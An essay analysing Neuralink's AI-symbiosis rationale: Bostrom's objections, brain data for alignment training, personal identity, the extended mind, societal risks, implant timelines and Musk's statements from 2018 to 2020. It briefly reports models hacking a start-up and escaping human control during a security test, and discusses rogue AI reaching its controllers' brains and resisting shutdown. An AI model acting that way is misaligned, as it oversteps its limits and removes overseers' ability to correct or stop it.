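Bostrom had considered brain-computer interfaces in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group, lists them alongside two other routes to superintelligence from that chapter, enhanced biology and well-organised networks of people. Bostrom saw the attraction of adding a computer's perfect recall and fast arithmetic to a brain, but he thought healthy people were unlikely to adopt such implants widely soon. Surgery can cause infections and bleeding, electrodes can shift, and some Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had become less fluent and less attentive. He also thought people could get most of the benefits more cheaply and safely by using a computer outside the body with their eyes and fingers.

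His more basic objection would apply even if the surgery were perfect. Sending more data into a brain would do little to speed up thinking unless the parts that interpret the data improved too. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so nearly all of it would need an artificial replacement. Anyone who could build that replacement would already have human-level AI and could run it on a computer without implanting it in anyone.

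Bostrom's argument is about whether implants could produce a superintelligence. People cite it against Neuralink, but as niplav points out, it doesn't address whether the result would be aligned. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quoted the same passages and took a more favourable view of interfaces. The commenter preferred a solution to the alignment problem but thought interfaces might be "a sensible backup plan" if progress on alignment was slow and other threats to humanity loomed.

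A backup has to work when the AI is already very powerful, and by then the human half of the partnership may be a handicap. The AI limits the partnership while it is weaker than people, but niplav argues that once it is stronger, the person becomes the bottleneck, because the AI has to slow down and translate its increasingly alien ideas into human terms. In chess, for example, a person working with a program could beat a program playing alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help. A company or army that let its AI act alone would have a similar advantage over one that waited for a linked person.

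Researchers who make AI more powerful could use the implants too, and niplav expects no net benefit if they and safety researchers speed up equally. That would change if the implants made people wiser as well as cleverer, or if a company such as Neuralink got far ahead and supplied them only to organisations working on alignment. Greater intelligence alone might also help if researchers ignore the danger mainly because they haven't had time to work through the arguments.

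### Brain data as a way to teach an AI

Brain interfaces might help more during an AI's training than as a permanent link to the finished system. Alignment is hard partly because people are bad at explaining what they value, and brain recordings might supply some of what they leave out.

In the simplest proposal that niplav describes, an AI presents a person with possible outcomes, the interface records how desirable each one seems to them, and the AI looks for ways to reach the highest-scoring ones. In another, the person follows the AI's reasoning in real time and reacts as soon as something looks wrong. In a more drastic version, linked people would work as part of the system, doing the long-term planning, where dangerous goals may be most likely to appear, and leaving the short-term tasks to the AI.

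Some safety researchers have suggested recording people's brains while they answer questions. Half an hour of this would yield far more, and perhaps better, data than the typed answers alone. A model that learns only from the answers may arrive at them in some inhuman way, but one that also learns to predict the brain activity behind them might reason more like people do. The recordings could also capture several reactions at once instead of a simple yes or no, for example that a person finds a proposal exciting, funny and slightly repellent.

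This would be a much smaller undertaking than Musk's. The devices would only need to read brain activity, so they would give the AI no way to alter it. Equipment outside the skull might be good enough, although nobody knows how much detail the method requires. A few hundred volunteers might supply the data for an AI used by billions of people, who would not need implants.

The recordings would be hard to interpret. A computer would first have to learn which signals go with which feelings, and asking people to rate things from one to ten might work nearly as well for far less money. niplav also doubts that the brain clearly separates a person's ultimate values from their habits and means to an end. A recording of someone procrastinating would contain two conflicting wishes, without showing which one the AI should serve.

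An AI that was sure it had read someone's values correctly could be more dangerous than one that was uncertain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, because their objection is evidence about what they want. If brain data made the machine confident but wrong, it would no longer have that reason to ask or to allow itself to be switched off.

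After this review, niplav valued research on interfaces for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but admitted to not having thought much about the number. niplav still considered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI's network, a better use of researchers' time.

### Would the merged person be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks merging with AI might not protect anyone, because the person who merges might not survive. According to Futurism, she wrote in the *Financial Times* that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

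An enhancement benefits someone only if that person still exists afterwards. Philosophers use the term "essential properties" for the characteristics that a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist, and they disagree about which ones people have. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, compare four answers, which have very different implications for someone who wants to replace much of their brain with chips:

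| View | What a person essentially is | What happens to someone who replaces much of their brain |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | The matter of the body and brain | They cease to exist |
| Dualism | A soul or other non-physical self | They survive if the soul stays with the altered brain |
| Psychological theories | Memories, beliefs and personality | They survive if enough of these carry over |
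| No-self view | Nothing; the self is an illusion | Nobody existed to be lost |

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a bundle of enhancements called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. According to brain-based materialism, the customer would die. People who favour merging usually reply that the mind is like software, which can run on a chip as well as on a brain. Turner and Schneider answer that a program, like an equation, is abstract and has no place or time, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. This answer is less decisive than they suggest, because a running program also exists in time and causes things to happen.

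*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up in the new body. The android believes it is Jake, but the man in the scanner also remembers being Jake, and he still has the tumour. They can't both be the original, so having the right memories and personality can't be enough to make someone the same person.

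Schneider also worries that chips may not be able to support consciousness. If so, someone who replaced the wrong parts of their brain might keep talking and working without experiencing anything. She thinks doctors could test this with patients who receive chips for medical reasons, by asking whether any part of their experience has disappeared.

Most of these cases involve replacing or copying a brain, but Neuralink's threads connect to neurons and leave them in place. Someone with an implant would therefore remain the same person on almost any view of personal identity. Schneider's argument is more convincing about a long series of additions. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) describes someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, gets another years later to connect herself to the internet, and keeps adding more. Schneider asks at what point she would no longer be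 the same person.

Musk couldn't easily avoid this problem by keeping the AI's contribution small, since he wanted a third layer vastly more intelligent than the cortex. A person who gets only a little from the AI is plainly still there but hasn't caught up with other AI systems. The combination may catch up if the AI contributes nearly everything, but then something new is doing most of the thinking.

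The risk might still be worth taking. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Schneider which enhancements she would accept. She said she would prefer slow, biological ones that did not damage the brain, but that if a brain tumour had left her a month to live, she might try some chips and hope to get lucky. Someone who expected AI to wipe out humanity could reason the same way, provided the chips did reduce the danger.

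### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a philosophy paper published 18 years before Musk founded Neuralink, argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Musk could have found better support there for his idea of an AI that feels like oneself.

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the mind takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

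Their best-known example concerns two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down everything he learns, and goes too. People would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked up the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also describe Otto himself as a combination of a living body and outside resources.

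If they are right, Musk's remark that people with phones are already cyborgs is close to literally true, and an AI could add to a person without replacing them. This would also ease the worry that implants make people dependent on machines. Turner and Schneider accept that a device that really is part of someone's mind arguably makes that person more autonomous.

However, the paper counts against Musk on bandwidth. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that Inga probably has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook, but they don't think this affects what he believes. They imagine that Inga has a friend, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy is less efficient than Inga, but she still believes whatever she can retrieve without a struggle. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it, can easily find what he needs,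 and trusts it. By this standard, speed matters very little once access is easy.

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that Otto's notes count as beliefs partly because he consciously accepted them in the past, although they call this condition arguable. New ideas from an AI would not meet this condition, and new ideas are the reason for having the AI. People could still accept them automatically, as Otto accepts his notes, but that habit would help an AI with bad goals.

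An AI could be part of someone's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense and still pursue goals other than that person's. Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might hold some of the other's beliefs, much as the notebook holds Otto's. That partner still has their own plans and can lie about what they remember.

Brie Gertler argues that the mind, in the sense that matters for the self, is narrower than most philosophers believe. *Cyborg Divas and Hybrid Minds*, which Schneider wrote with Joseph Corabi, makes personal identity depend on the aspects of thinking that surround consciousness. Even Clark and Chalmers thought that experiences might depend only on what happens inside the head. If so, an AI on a remote computer could hold many of a person's beliefs without preserving what that person most wanted to save.

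### A billion people from Krypton

Implanting a billion people would take 500 years at two million operations a year, the rate that laser eye surgery had reached. Surgical robots would have to work much faster, and somebody would have to pay for the operations. Schneider fears that only an elite would get implants, and she told Horgan that the result could be "a digital divide of the mind". Armies might be among the first customers, so the first people enhanced this way might be soldiers under orders. *AI as IA* (2025) cites a report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering interfaces that would let soldiers and commanders communicate silently and decide faster.

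If a billion people were linked to AI, most would also share a handful of systems rather than each having an independent one, because few companies can afford to build the most capable AIs. Musk later founded one of those companies.

AI systems can check one another if they fail independently, but not if they share the same flaw. Suppose that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of having harmful goals. If people use five AIs that fail independently, the chance that three or more have harmful goals is under 1 per cent. If everyone uses the same AI, or five AIs that share the same flaw, the chance is still 10 per cent, however many people are linked to them.

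A company that owns an AI its customers experience as themselves could change how they think overnight by updating it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry somebody else had put in his notebook, but leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* argues that people should therefore examine the legal and economic framework behind technologies that form minds, and the values that go into their design.

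Schneider warned more bluntly that, without laws to prevent it, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and dictatorships would have "the ultimate mind control device". *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes a remedy based on fiduciary duties, which require a trustee, for example, to put a client's interests first. Developers would build these duties into the AI systems that interpret brain signals, and legislation and oversight bodies would reinforce them. Such rules could do a lot to restrain a greedy company. But an AI that reliably puts its user's interests first is an aligned AI, so this remedy would not be available if alignment had failed.

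Brain implants would be an unusually tempting target for hackers, because a flaw in a popular one would affect many people at once. To prevent an attack, the manufacturer would have to find every flaw before an attacker found one. Engineers are working on the safety of such devices, and *When Certificates Fail* (2026) proposes a framework for the AI models embedded in neural interfaces. But a superintelligent AI would be harder to defend against than human hackers.

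The comparison with Krypton also assumes that equally strong people cancel one another out. That may be true of fist fights, but not of a weapon that one person can use against everybody. Suppose a billion linked people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying to release a devastating virus. The chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63 per cent

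If everyone else can stop 99 out of 100 attempts, the yearly risk of a successful attack falls to about 1 per cent, which is still high for a risk that recurs every year. People's safety in such a world depends mostly on how good the defence is, which varies with the weapon. A software company can protect all its customers with one update, but health workers have to vaccinate people one by one while the virus spreads.

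### People who refuse

If the interface worked well, people who refused it would be at a disadvantage. Schneider expects people to feel pressure to accept implants to compete for jobs or do well at college. Turner and Schneider add that schools, employers and governments might require implants and use them to collect data and track people. Most advocates of enhancement insist that it should be optional, but Musk's plan gives governments a reason to require it, because the plan relies on people with interfaces to restrain one another, and each refusal leaves fewer people to do so. Schneider wants individuals and the wider culture to decide the future of the mind. She has little faith in the ethics boards of large AI companies, which she compares to a fox guarding a henhouse.

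Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that if people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, perhaps they have gone wrong somewhere. Musk might have agreed, but he was convinced people would build superintelligence anyway. Russell thought developers could still choose to build a different kind of AI, and if he is right, the surgery is unnecessary.

### Is it still better than a monopoly?

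Spreading power could go wrong in all these ways and still be the better choice. If a monopolist turns out to be cruel or badly mistaken, nobody else can correct the mistake, and the monopolist is unlikely to hand power back. A world with many powerful people may have more accidents and crimes, but its people can learn from them and agree on limits later, as governments have done with some weapons. Musk's preference for a mediocre outcome over a gamble is therefore reasonable, but it is much harder to defend if a single attacker could kill everyone, because that would be permanent too.

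But this is mainly an argument for giving people their own AI systems, which they can use without surgery. Implants could just as easily strengthen a monopoly. *A New X-Risk Factor: Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 essay cited by niplav, argues that implants could help make a global totalitarian government permanent. Such a government might be able to detect dissent in people's brains before they voiced it.

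### How far it would help against each danger

A two-way link would probably make a rogue AI more dangerous, because it would leave the AI's goals unchanged and give it access to the brains of the people responsible for controlling it. Using brain recordings to train AI could make a rogue AI less likely, but that would contribute to alignment rather than hedge against its failure.

The interface could help people resist a monopoly if they already had independent AI systems and nobody else could alter their implants. Most of the protection would come from the independent systems. Someone using their own AI with a keyboard would be slower than someone using one through an implant, but both would be far better off than someone who could use only what the monopolist allowed.

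The interface makes the most sense as a way to avoid being left behind by a friendly AI. Nobody would have to rely on the link to restrain the AI, and Clark and Chalmers give some reason to think that the AI's help could count as the person's own thinking. The researcher whose AI had answered every question in her field might follow more of its discoveries, though she would still be slower than the AI and would seldom lead. A friendly AI could also help people design a safer interface than they could make by themselves, and they could take as long as they liked to decide whether they wanted it.

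## Could the interface arrive before superintelligence?

To protect people from a rogue AI or a monopolist, the interface would have to be working before either became too strong to resist. Musk recognised this in 2017, when he told Wait But Why that "the pace of progress in this direction matters a lot" and that he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface. His wording allows the interface to arrive second if the gap is short, but he never said how short. The longest safe gap could be less than a month or more than ten years, depending on whether the first superintelligent systems all behave well.

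### Musk's estimate of 8 to 10 years

In April 2017 Musk thought the device was "about 8 to 10 years away" from being usable by people without disabilities, which meant between 2025 and 2027. He added that this depended heavily on when regulators approved it and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities.

Urban got very different answers from other people. Naam thought it might be 50 years, or about 2067, before people started getting implants for reasons other than disability, and that mass adoption would take even longer, though he hoped he was wrong. One neuroscientist expected Urban to have a whole-brain interface in his lifetime. Mark Zuckerberg said only that he would be disappointed if there were no progress in 25 years towards "thinking things to computers", which paralysed patients can already do. Urban took the disagreement as a sign that nobody really knew.

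Nearly all of Musk's ten years have now passed, and regulators account for only a small part of the delay. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Musk's brain implant company given human study approval*, citing Reuters, reports that Musk had predicted the start of human trials at least four times since 2019. Neuralink did not apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until early 2022. The FDA rejected the application, partly because of concerns about the lithium battery, then allowed a first trial in May 2023.

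The rejection therefore caused a delay of a little over a year. Adding that to Musk's later date gives 2028, but the company's target is now later than that. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*, Dongjin Seo, the co-founder who is now president, wants to put an implant in one "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, 13 years after Musk made his estimate.

### From 500 neurons to a million

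Urban also tried to work out how long the engineering might take. Getting from the 500 or so neurons that the best equipment could follow in 2017 to the million that the Neuralink team hoped for meant a 2,000-fold increase, so the number would have to double just under 11 times:

years needed = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 500) × doubling time ≈ 11 × doubling time

Urban says the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. If the number of recorded neurons grew as quickly, it would reach a million in about 2034. If engineers instead added 500 neurons every 18 months, they would not reach a million until 5017.

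The actual pace has been somewhere in between. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) covers 56 studies from about five decades, over which the largest number of neurons recorded simultaneously in any animal doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, the number would reach a million at the end of this century, and Urban calculated that it would cover every neuron in a human brain in 2225.

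Stevenson and Kording also predicted that researchers would be recording about 1,000 neurons by 2026. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that they were largely right. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons, and many use Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with thousands of recording sites. Two of these probes gave researchers access to more than 6,000 sites in one mouse, although each probe can record from only hundreds of sites at a time and has to switch between them.

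Newer data suggest that the pace has increased, but estimates of the increase vary. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, reports that Stevenson had lowered his estimate of the doubling time to 6 years, though Stevenson Lab's page *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about 7. The usual method fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gives every recording equal weight. The post instead gives more weight to the largest recordings and gets 4.5 years. A curve that allowed the pace itself to increase fitted the data better and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

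Starting from 500 neurons in 2017, these rates give very different dates:

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Year of a million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Transistors on a chip | 2034 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, if the pace stays constant | 2057 |
| 4.5 to 5.6 years | Stevenson's later analysis | 2067 to 2079 |
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 2098 |

If the pace keeps increasing as it does on xcorr's curve, the date moves earlier, to 2045. The author warns that this projection ignores any limit on what electrodes can do and any breakthrough that might replace them. Methods that record neurons with light are improving faster, with a doubling time of a little under two years. But brain tissue scatters light, and the cells usually have to carry a dye or an added gene that makes them glow.

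All these dates are for the best laboratory recordings, most of them from animals. A device for healthy people would also have to be safe and last for decades. A million neurons is only one in 20,000 of those in the human cortex, so even on the earliest date no one would have a whole-brain interface.

### Implants and AI in late 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). That is roughly five times as many electrodes as any human brain had held in 2017, but the company has not increased the number since Arbaugh received the first implant in January 2024. Within weeks, some of his threads pulled back, which left him with fewer working electrodes. If each electrode records one neuron on average, reaching a million neurons would still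 take almost ten doublings.

Neuralink says more than 30 people have received its implant, all in trials. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the FDA had cleared its first pivotal trial, the kind that gathers the evidence a company needs before it can sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial, called LINK, will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can use digital devices by thought. It will also assess the implant's long-term safety.

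unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) adds that the trial is open only to severely paralysed adults in the United States, who should expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink must then apply for permission to sell the device, and the FDA may need 12 to 18 months to review a new kind of brain implant. If the company waits for its participants to finish, it could hardly start selling before the end of 2029, and then only to patients.

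No healthy person seems to have an implant yet, since Seo still described implanting healthy people as a goal in May 2026 and the approvals cover only patients. Neuralink has made even less progress on writing to the brain, which Musk's symbiosis also requires. Its second product, Blindsight, is meant to send camera images to the visual cortex as electrical pulses, so that a blind person sees spots of light. This is much simpler than delivering an AI's answer so that it feels like one's own thought. On 3 December Musk said that the first human Blindsight implant was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

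AI systems can already carry out complicated tasks without a person directing each step. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes OpenAI's July disclosure that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test.

One incident can't show how reliably such systems would do useful work, and skill at hacking is not general intelligence. But AI can also spread much faster than implants. Software costs little to copy, so a company can run a new model on many computers at once, whereas Neuralink needed almost three years to operate on 30 people.

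Musk expects AI to pull much further ahead. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026) reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", which would be about 2031. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* reports that he also thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years.

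There are good reasons not to rely on this forecast. There is no agreed way to add up human intelligence, so it is unclear what would count as exceeding the sum. Musk also runs an AI company, which benefits when people expect a lot from AI. His forecasts about his own implants have been much too early. He once suggested that more than 1,000 people might have one by the end of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Ілон Маск розповів, коли чекати серійні мозкові чипи Neuralink*. In 2024 he guessed that the link might carry a million bits per second within five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

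Many specialists expect slower progress. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance that they would do so by 2047. Those answers are three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. Jephte Ioudom, who founded a data analytics consultancy, told Nairametrics that he expected AI to do amazing things within five years but not to surpass human intelligence, because the brain is complex and no two brains are the same. The variety of human brains is a reason to be careful about what "human intelligence" means, but it doesn't by itself limit what a machine can do.

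Neither date deserves much confidence. Ashlee Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, writes in *The Merge* that he cannot claim to know how fast AI or brain implants will progress.

### Could AI speed up the implants?

The dates for implants assume that people will do the research at roughly the pace they always have, but AI might speed it up. Urban expected machine learning to interpret the signals from a million neurons, and AI could also help engineers design electrodes, predict how tissue will react to them and guide surgical robots. Better software has already made up for some weaknesses in the hardware. According to unwire.hk, after Arbaugh's threads pulled back, Neuralink changed how it processed the remaining signals and reported that his performance improved.

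Other parts of the work are much harder to speed up. A trial that follows patients for 24 months takes 24 months, even if AI designs it. Nobody can be sure that an implant will last 20 years until some have lasted that long, though tests that artificially age its materials can give an early indication. If an interface for healthy people needed 20 years of research followed by 10 years of trials, approval and manufacturing, AI that made the research ten times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 12. Even faster research could save at most another two years.

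AI would also have to become good enough to transform neurotechnology well before it became superintelligent. If those two points are 15 years apart, there might be time for engineers to build the interface and for people to adopt it. If they are one or two years apart, superintelligence could arrive when the interface is still an excellent design that nobody has tested in a person. AI that can do scientific research quickly would probably also help researchers build better AI, which would shorten the time available.

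### What a fast or a slow forecast means for the hedge

If Musk is right about 2031, the interface will almost certainly be too late. To get from 1,024 electrodes to a million by then, Neuralink would have to double the number every six months. It would also have to add users extremely quickly, because Musk's protection against a monopoly depends on billions of people having the interface.

Musk's own forecasts suggest that widespread use of the interface would come after superintelligence. PC Gamer's *In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that 'hundreds of millions' of people will* reports his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would have Neuralink's implants within 20 years, or by 2044, which is 13 years after he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence. To reach even 100 million by 2044, the number of users would have to double about every ten months for 18 years. It has recently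 grown at close to that pace, from 12 people in September 2025 to just over 30 in November 2026, but the same pace would produce fewer than 2,000 users by the middle of 2031. Most of them would presumably be patients with implants designed to move a cursor.

The plan has a much better chance if superintelligence does not arrive until the 2070s. Even by Naam's guess, healthy people would have a few years to start using implants before then, and by the faster estimates of electrode growth, there would be a decade or more to improve them. But alignment researchers and regulators would have the same decades to work in, and the interface would be needed only if they still failed. They might, and a hedge that medical products largely pay for could still be worth having.

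Governments might also hold AI back until the interface was ready. That would solve the timing problem, but Musk proposed merging because he thought nobody would stop AI. If governments could delay superintelligence for 20 years while surgeons implanted a billion people, they could spend those years working on making AI safe, and extend the delay if they hadn't finished.

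## How did Musk present the AI argument from 2018 to 2020?

For two years after the Wait But Why essay, Neuralink showed the public almost nothing, and people learned about its purpose mainly from Musk's interviews. It then held two public events, in July 2019 and August 2020, where Musk shared the stage with engineers and surgeons who talked mostly about patients.

### Two interviews in 2018

According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, Musk said on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast on 7 September 2018 that AI worried him less than it used to, but only because he had become more fatalistic. He said he had spent years asking people, including Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, to slow AI down or regulate it, but "nobody listened". Carmakers had fought compulsory seat belts for more than a decade, he said, and AI would not leave that much time for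 regulation.

Musk expected the first danger to come from people using AI as a weapon against one another. He said later AI would be "outside of human control", which could turn out terribly or very well. When Rogan asked whether people would merge with AI or give way to it, Musk said merging was probably the best scenario: "If you can't beat it, join it." He called symbiosis the purpose of Neuralink "from a long term existential standpoint". When Rogan asked for the best case, Musk described superhuman thinking for anyone who wanted it. The passage on Neuralink is about a thirtieth of the transcript and doesn't mention medicine.

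Musk also made two statements about control of AI that seem to conflict. He told Rogan that "we will not control it", and minutes later said that if billions of people had the interface, humanity's future would reflect "the sum of human will". The statements are compatible if the first is about AI that has separated from people, since he thought an interface with enough bandwidth would prevent that separation.

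Two months later, in the Axios interview, Musk warned of an AI monopoly and proposed symbiosis as a "democratization of intelligence". He called this a long-term aspiration, probably about a decade away. This time he also described medical uses. Electrodes in the motor cortex could send signals past a severed spinal cord to small controllers near the muscles, and an implant might help old people with memory loss. Axios's written account includes a few lines on medicine, and most of the rest is about AI.

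Some of the dangers Musk described to Axios had little to do with Neuralink, since a brain interface would not obviously stop them. He warned that someone could cheaply build a swarm of drones that recognise a person's face and explode, and that AI could sway elections by adjusting propaganda within milliseconds.

### The launch event of July 2019

Neuralink first presented its technology on 16 July 2019 at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. It held the event to recruit staff, according to Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *What's new and what isn't about Elon Musk's brain-computer interface* (2019) described the three-hour event as part marketing spectacle and part dry technical explanation.

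Musk opened by saying that even a benign AI would leave people behind, adding "and let's hope it is benign", as The Rooster reported. A fast interface would let them "go along for the ride". Cuthbertson (2020), in *Neuralink event as it happened*, recalled him also saying that the technology would first solve brain diseases, then create "a well-aligned future" and ultimately achieve symbiosis. Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI* took the well-aligned future to mean one in which the interface had reduced the existential threat from AI. Musk borrowed "aligned" from alignment research, but he still proposed a faster connection as the remedy.

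Musk's colleagues talked about patients and earlier research. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is almost ready to start reading human minds* (2019) reported that Matthew MacDougall, the company's head neurosurgeon, said the first studies would involve people with complete paralysis. Sabes said the science of stimulating the brain went back over a century. A Financial Times report in the Los Angeles Times (2019) said Hodak admitted he had doubted Musk's ideas when Musk first approached him. "Neuralink didn't come out of nowhere," Hodak told Cavuoto in *Neuralink Event Reveals Neurotech Collaborations* (2019), crediting cochlear implants, deep brain stimulation and other existing devices.

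Musk and the scientists differed in emphasis. Musk presented medicine as the first stage of a plan to deal with AI, while the scientists presented the implant as the latest in a long line of medical devices. But Musk also said it was important to treat brain diseases, and MacDougall hoped that healthy people would eventually choose the operation.

The technical paper that accompanied the event followed the scientists' approach, although it was credited to "Elon Musk & Neuralink". Gizmodo quotes its abstract on a system with up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 threads. The abstract introduces brain interfaces as a way to restore movement and sensation and treat neurological disorders, and it doesn't mention AI. That omission reveals little about anyone's motives, because engineers usually limit a technical paper to what they have built.

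### The Fridman interview of November 2019

Musk made the connection between medicine and AI clearest in his conversation with Lex Fridman, which Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #49 (2019)* dates to 12 November 2019. Fridman asked whether more safety research, settling other planets, or merging with AI was the most promising way to escape harm from AI. Musk talked about safety research, although he owned companies devoted to the other two. In a machine transcript, he says that AI safety needs more investment and that a government agency should oversee AI as others oversee cars and aircraft.

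Later Fridman asked what excited him about Neuralink. Musk first mentioned memory loss, schizophrenia and injuries to the brain and spinal cord, then said treating them would be "steps to address the existential risk associated with digital superintelligence". He wanted an interface before the singularity "or at least not long after it", using "singularity" to mean the point at which superintelligence makes the future unpredictable.

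He also estimated, not very seriously, the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI. He said it was "above zero percent" and referred to a joke in the film *Dumb and Dumber* about odds of one in a million. He added that the odds might improve to one in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten, depending on how fast the company progressed. Such odds could not justify neglecting other safety work, and Musk's answer about regulation suggests that he agreed.

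The same interview shows why he cared so much about the surgical robot. Musk told Fridman that an operation that relied on neurosurgeons could never reach enough people, and that it needed to reach many because "we want the future to be determined by a large number of humans". The Economist's *Elon Musk wants to link brains directly to machines* reported that the robot could insert six threads a minute, so all 96 would take 16 minutes. A faster operation would help patients, but Musk also saw it as a safeguard against a few people controlling AI.

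### "It's not a requirement"

By the time Musk returned to Rogan's podcast in May 2020, medicine came first. In Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020), the discussion of Neuralink runs for about 42 minutes. Musk described a device an inch across that would replace a piece of skull, and said it could in principle restore sight and movement, stop epileptic seizures, and help people with strokes or Alzheimer's disease. He and Rogan spent roughly eight minutes on medicine and ten on AI. They spent most of the rest on wordless communication, replaying memories, and whether life is a simulation.

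Musk repeated that people would be left behind even in a benign AI scenario. When Rogan suggested that symbiosis was almost "a requirement for survival", Musk replied, "It's not a requirement," and said people would need it only if they wanted to be along for the ride. In 2018 he had described the same goal to Rogan in existential terms.

But less than two minutes earlier, he had said that people should worry about AI being "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will". This fear of losing control is hard to reconcile with treating the interface as optional, because his proposed protection relied on very many people having one.

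Musk was also less troubled by inequality than he had been in 2017, when he told Urban that a single Superman would be dangerous. Rogan asked whether the first people with implants might get so far ahead that nobody could catch them. Musk said it was "not a super huge concern", because companies were already far more capable than individuals. He added that an implant might make someone ten times as productive, so they could borrow the money and quickly repay it. This addresses the price of an implant, but not the worry that the first users could stop others from catching up.

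Musk had a new explanation of how a medical implant might reach nearly everyone. People who live long enough tend to lose some memory, so almost everyone would eventually have a medical reason to get one. Engineers could then improve the implant's speed and abilities. Healthy people would not have to decide whether to have brain surgery, but most users would be old, and their number would grow only as fast as people fell ill.

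Musk did not sound hurried either. He said the first few versions would only treat brain injuries, full symbiosis might have to wait for "version 10 or something", and a whole-brain interface could be 25 years away. He conceded that full symbiosis would probably require opening much more of the skull.

### A slogan and a pig

On 9 July 2020 Musk reduced the argument to one line on Twitter: "If you can't beat em, join em – Neuralink's mission statement." According to The Independent, he also promised a progress update on 28 August. The post didn't include a warning about AI or mention any medical use. Musk had used almost the same words in both Rogan interviews and with Fridman, usually within a few minutes of a warning. Business Insider's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* (2020) notes that he had also said it to Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, at a conference in Shanghai.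 The Week (2020) nonetheless called the post "a far cry from his usual warnings" about AI.

Seven weeks later, at the promised update, Musk introduced Gertrude, a pig with a working implant. Popular Science's *Watch Elon Musk unveil the next version of his AI-powered brain implant* reports that he said the event's main purpose was recruiting and the device's primary objective was to fix brain and spine problems. Vanian (2020), in *Elon Musk shows off Neuralink brain implant technology in a living pig*, lists blindness, seizures and insomnia among the conditions it targets.

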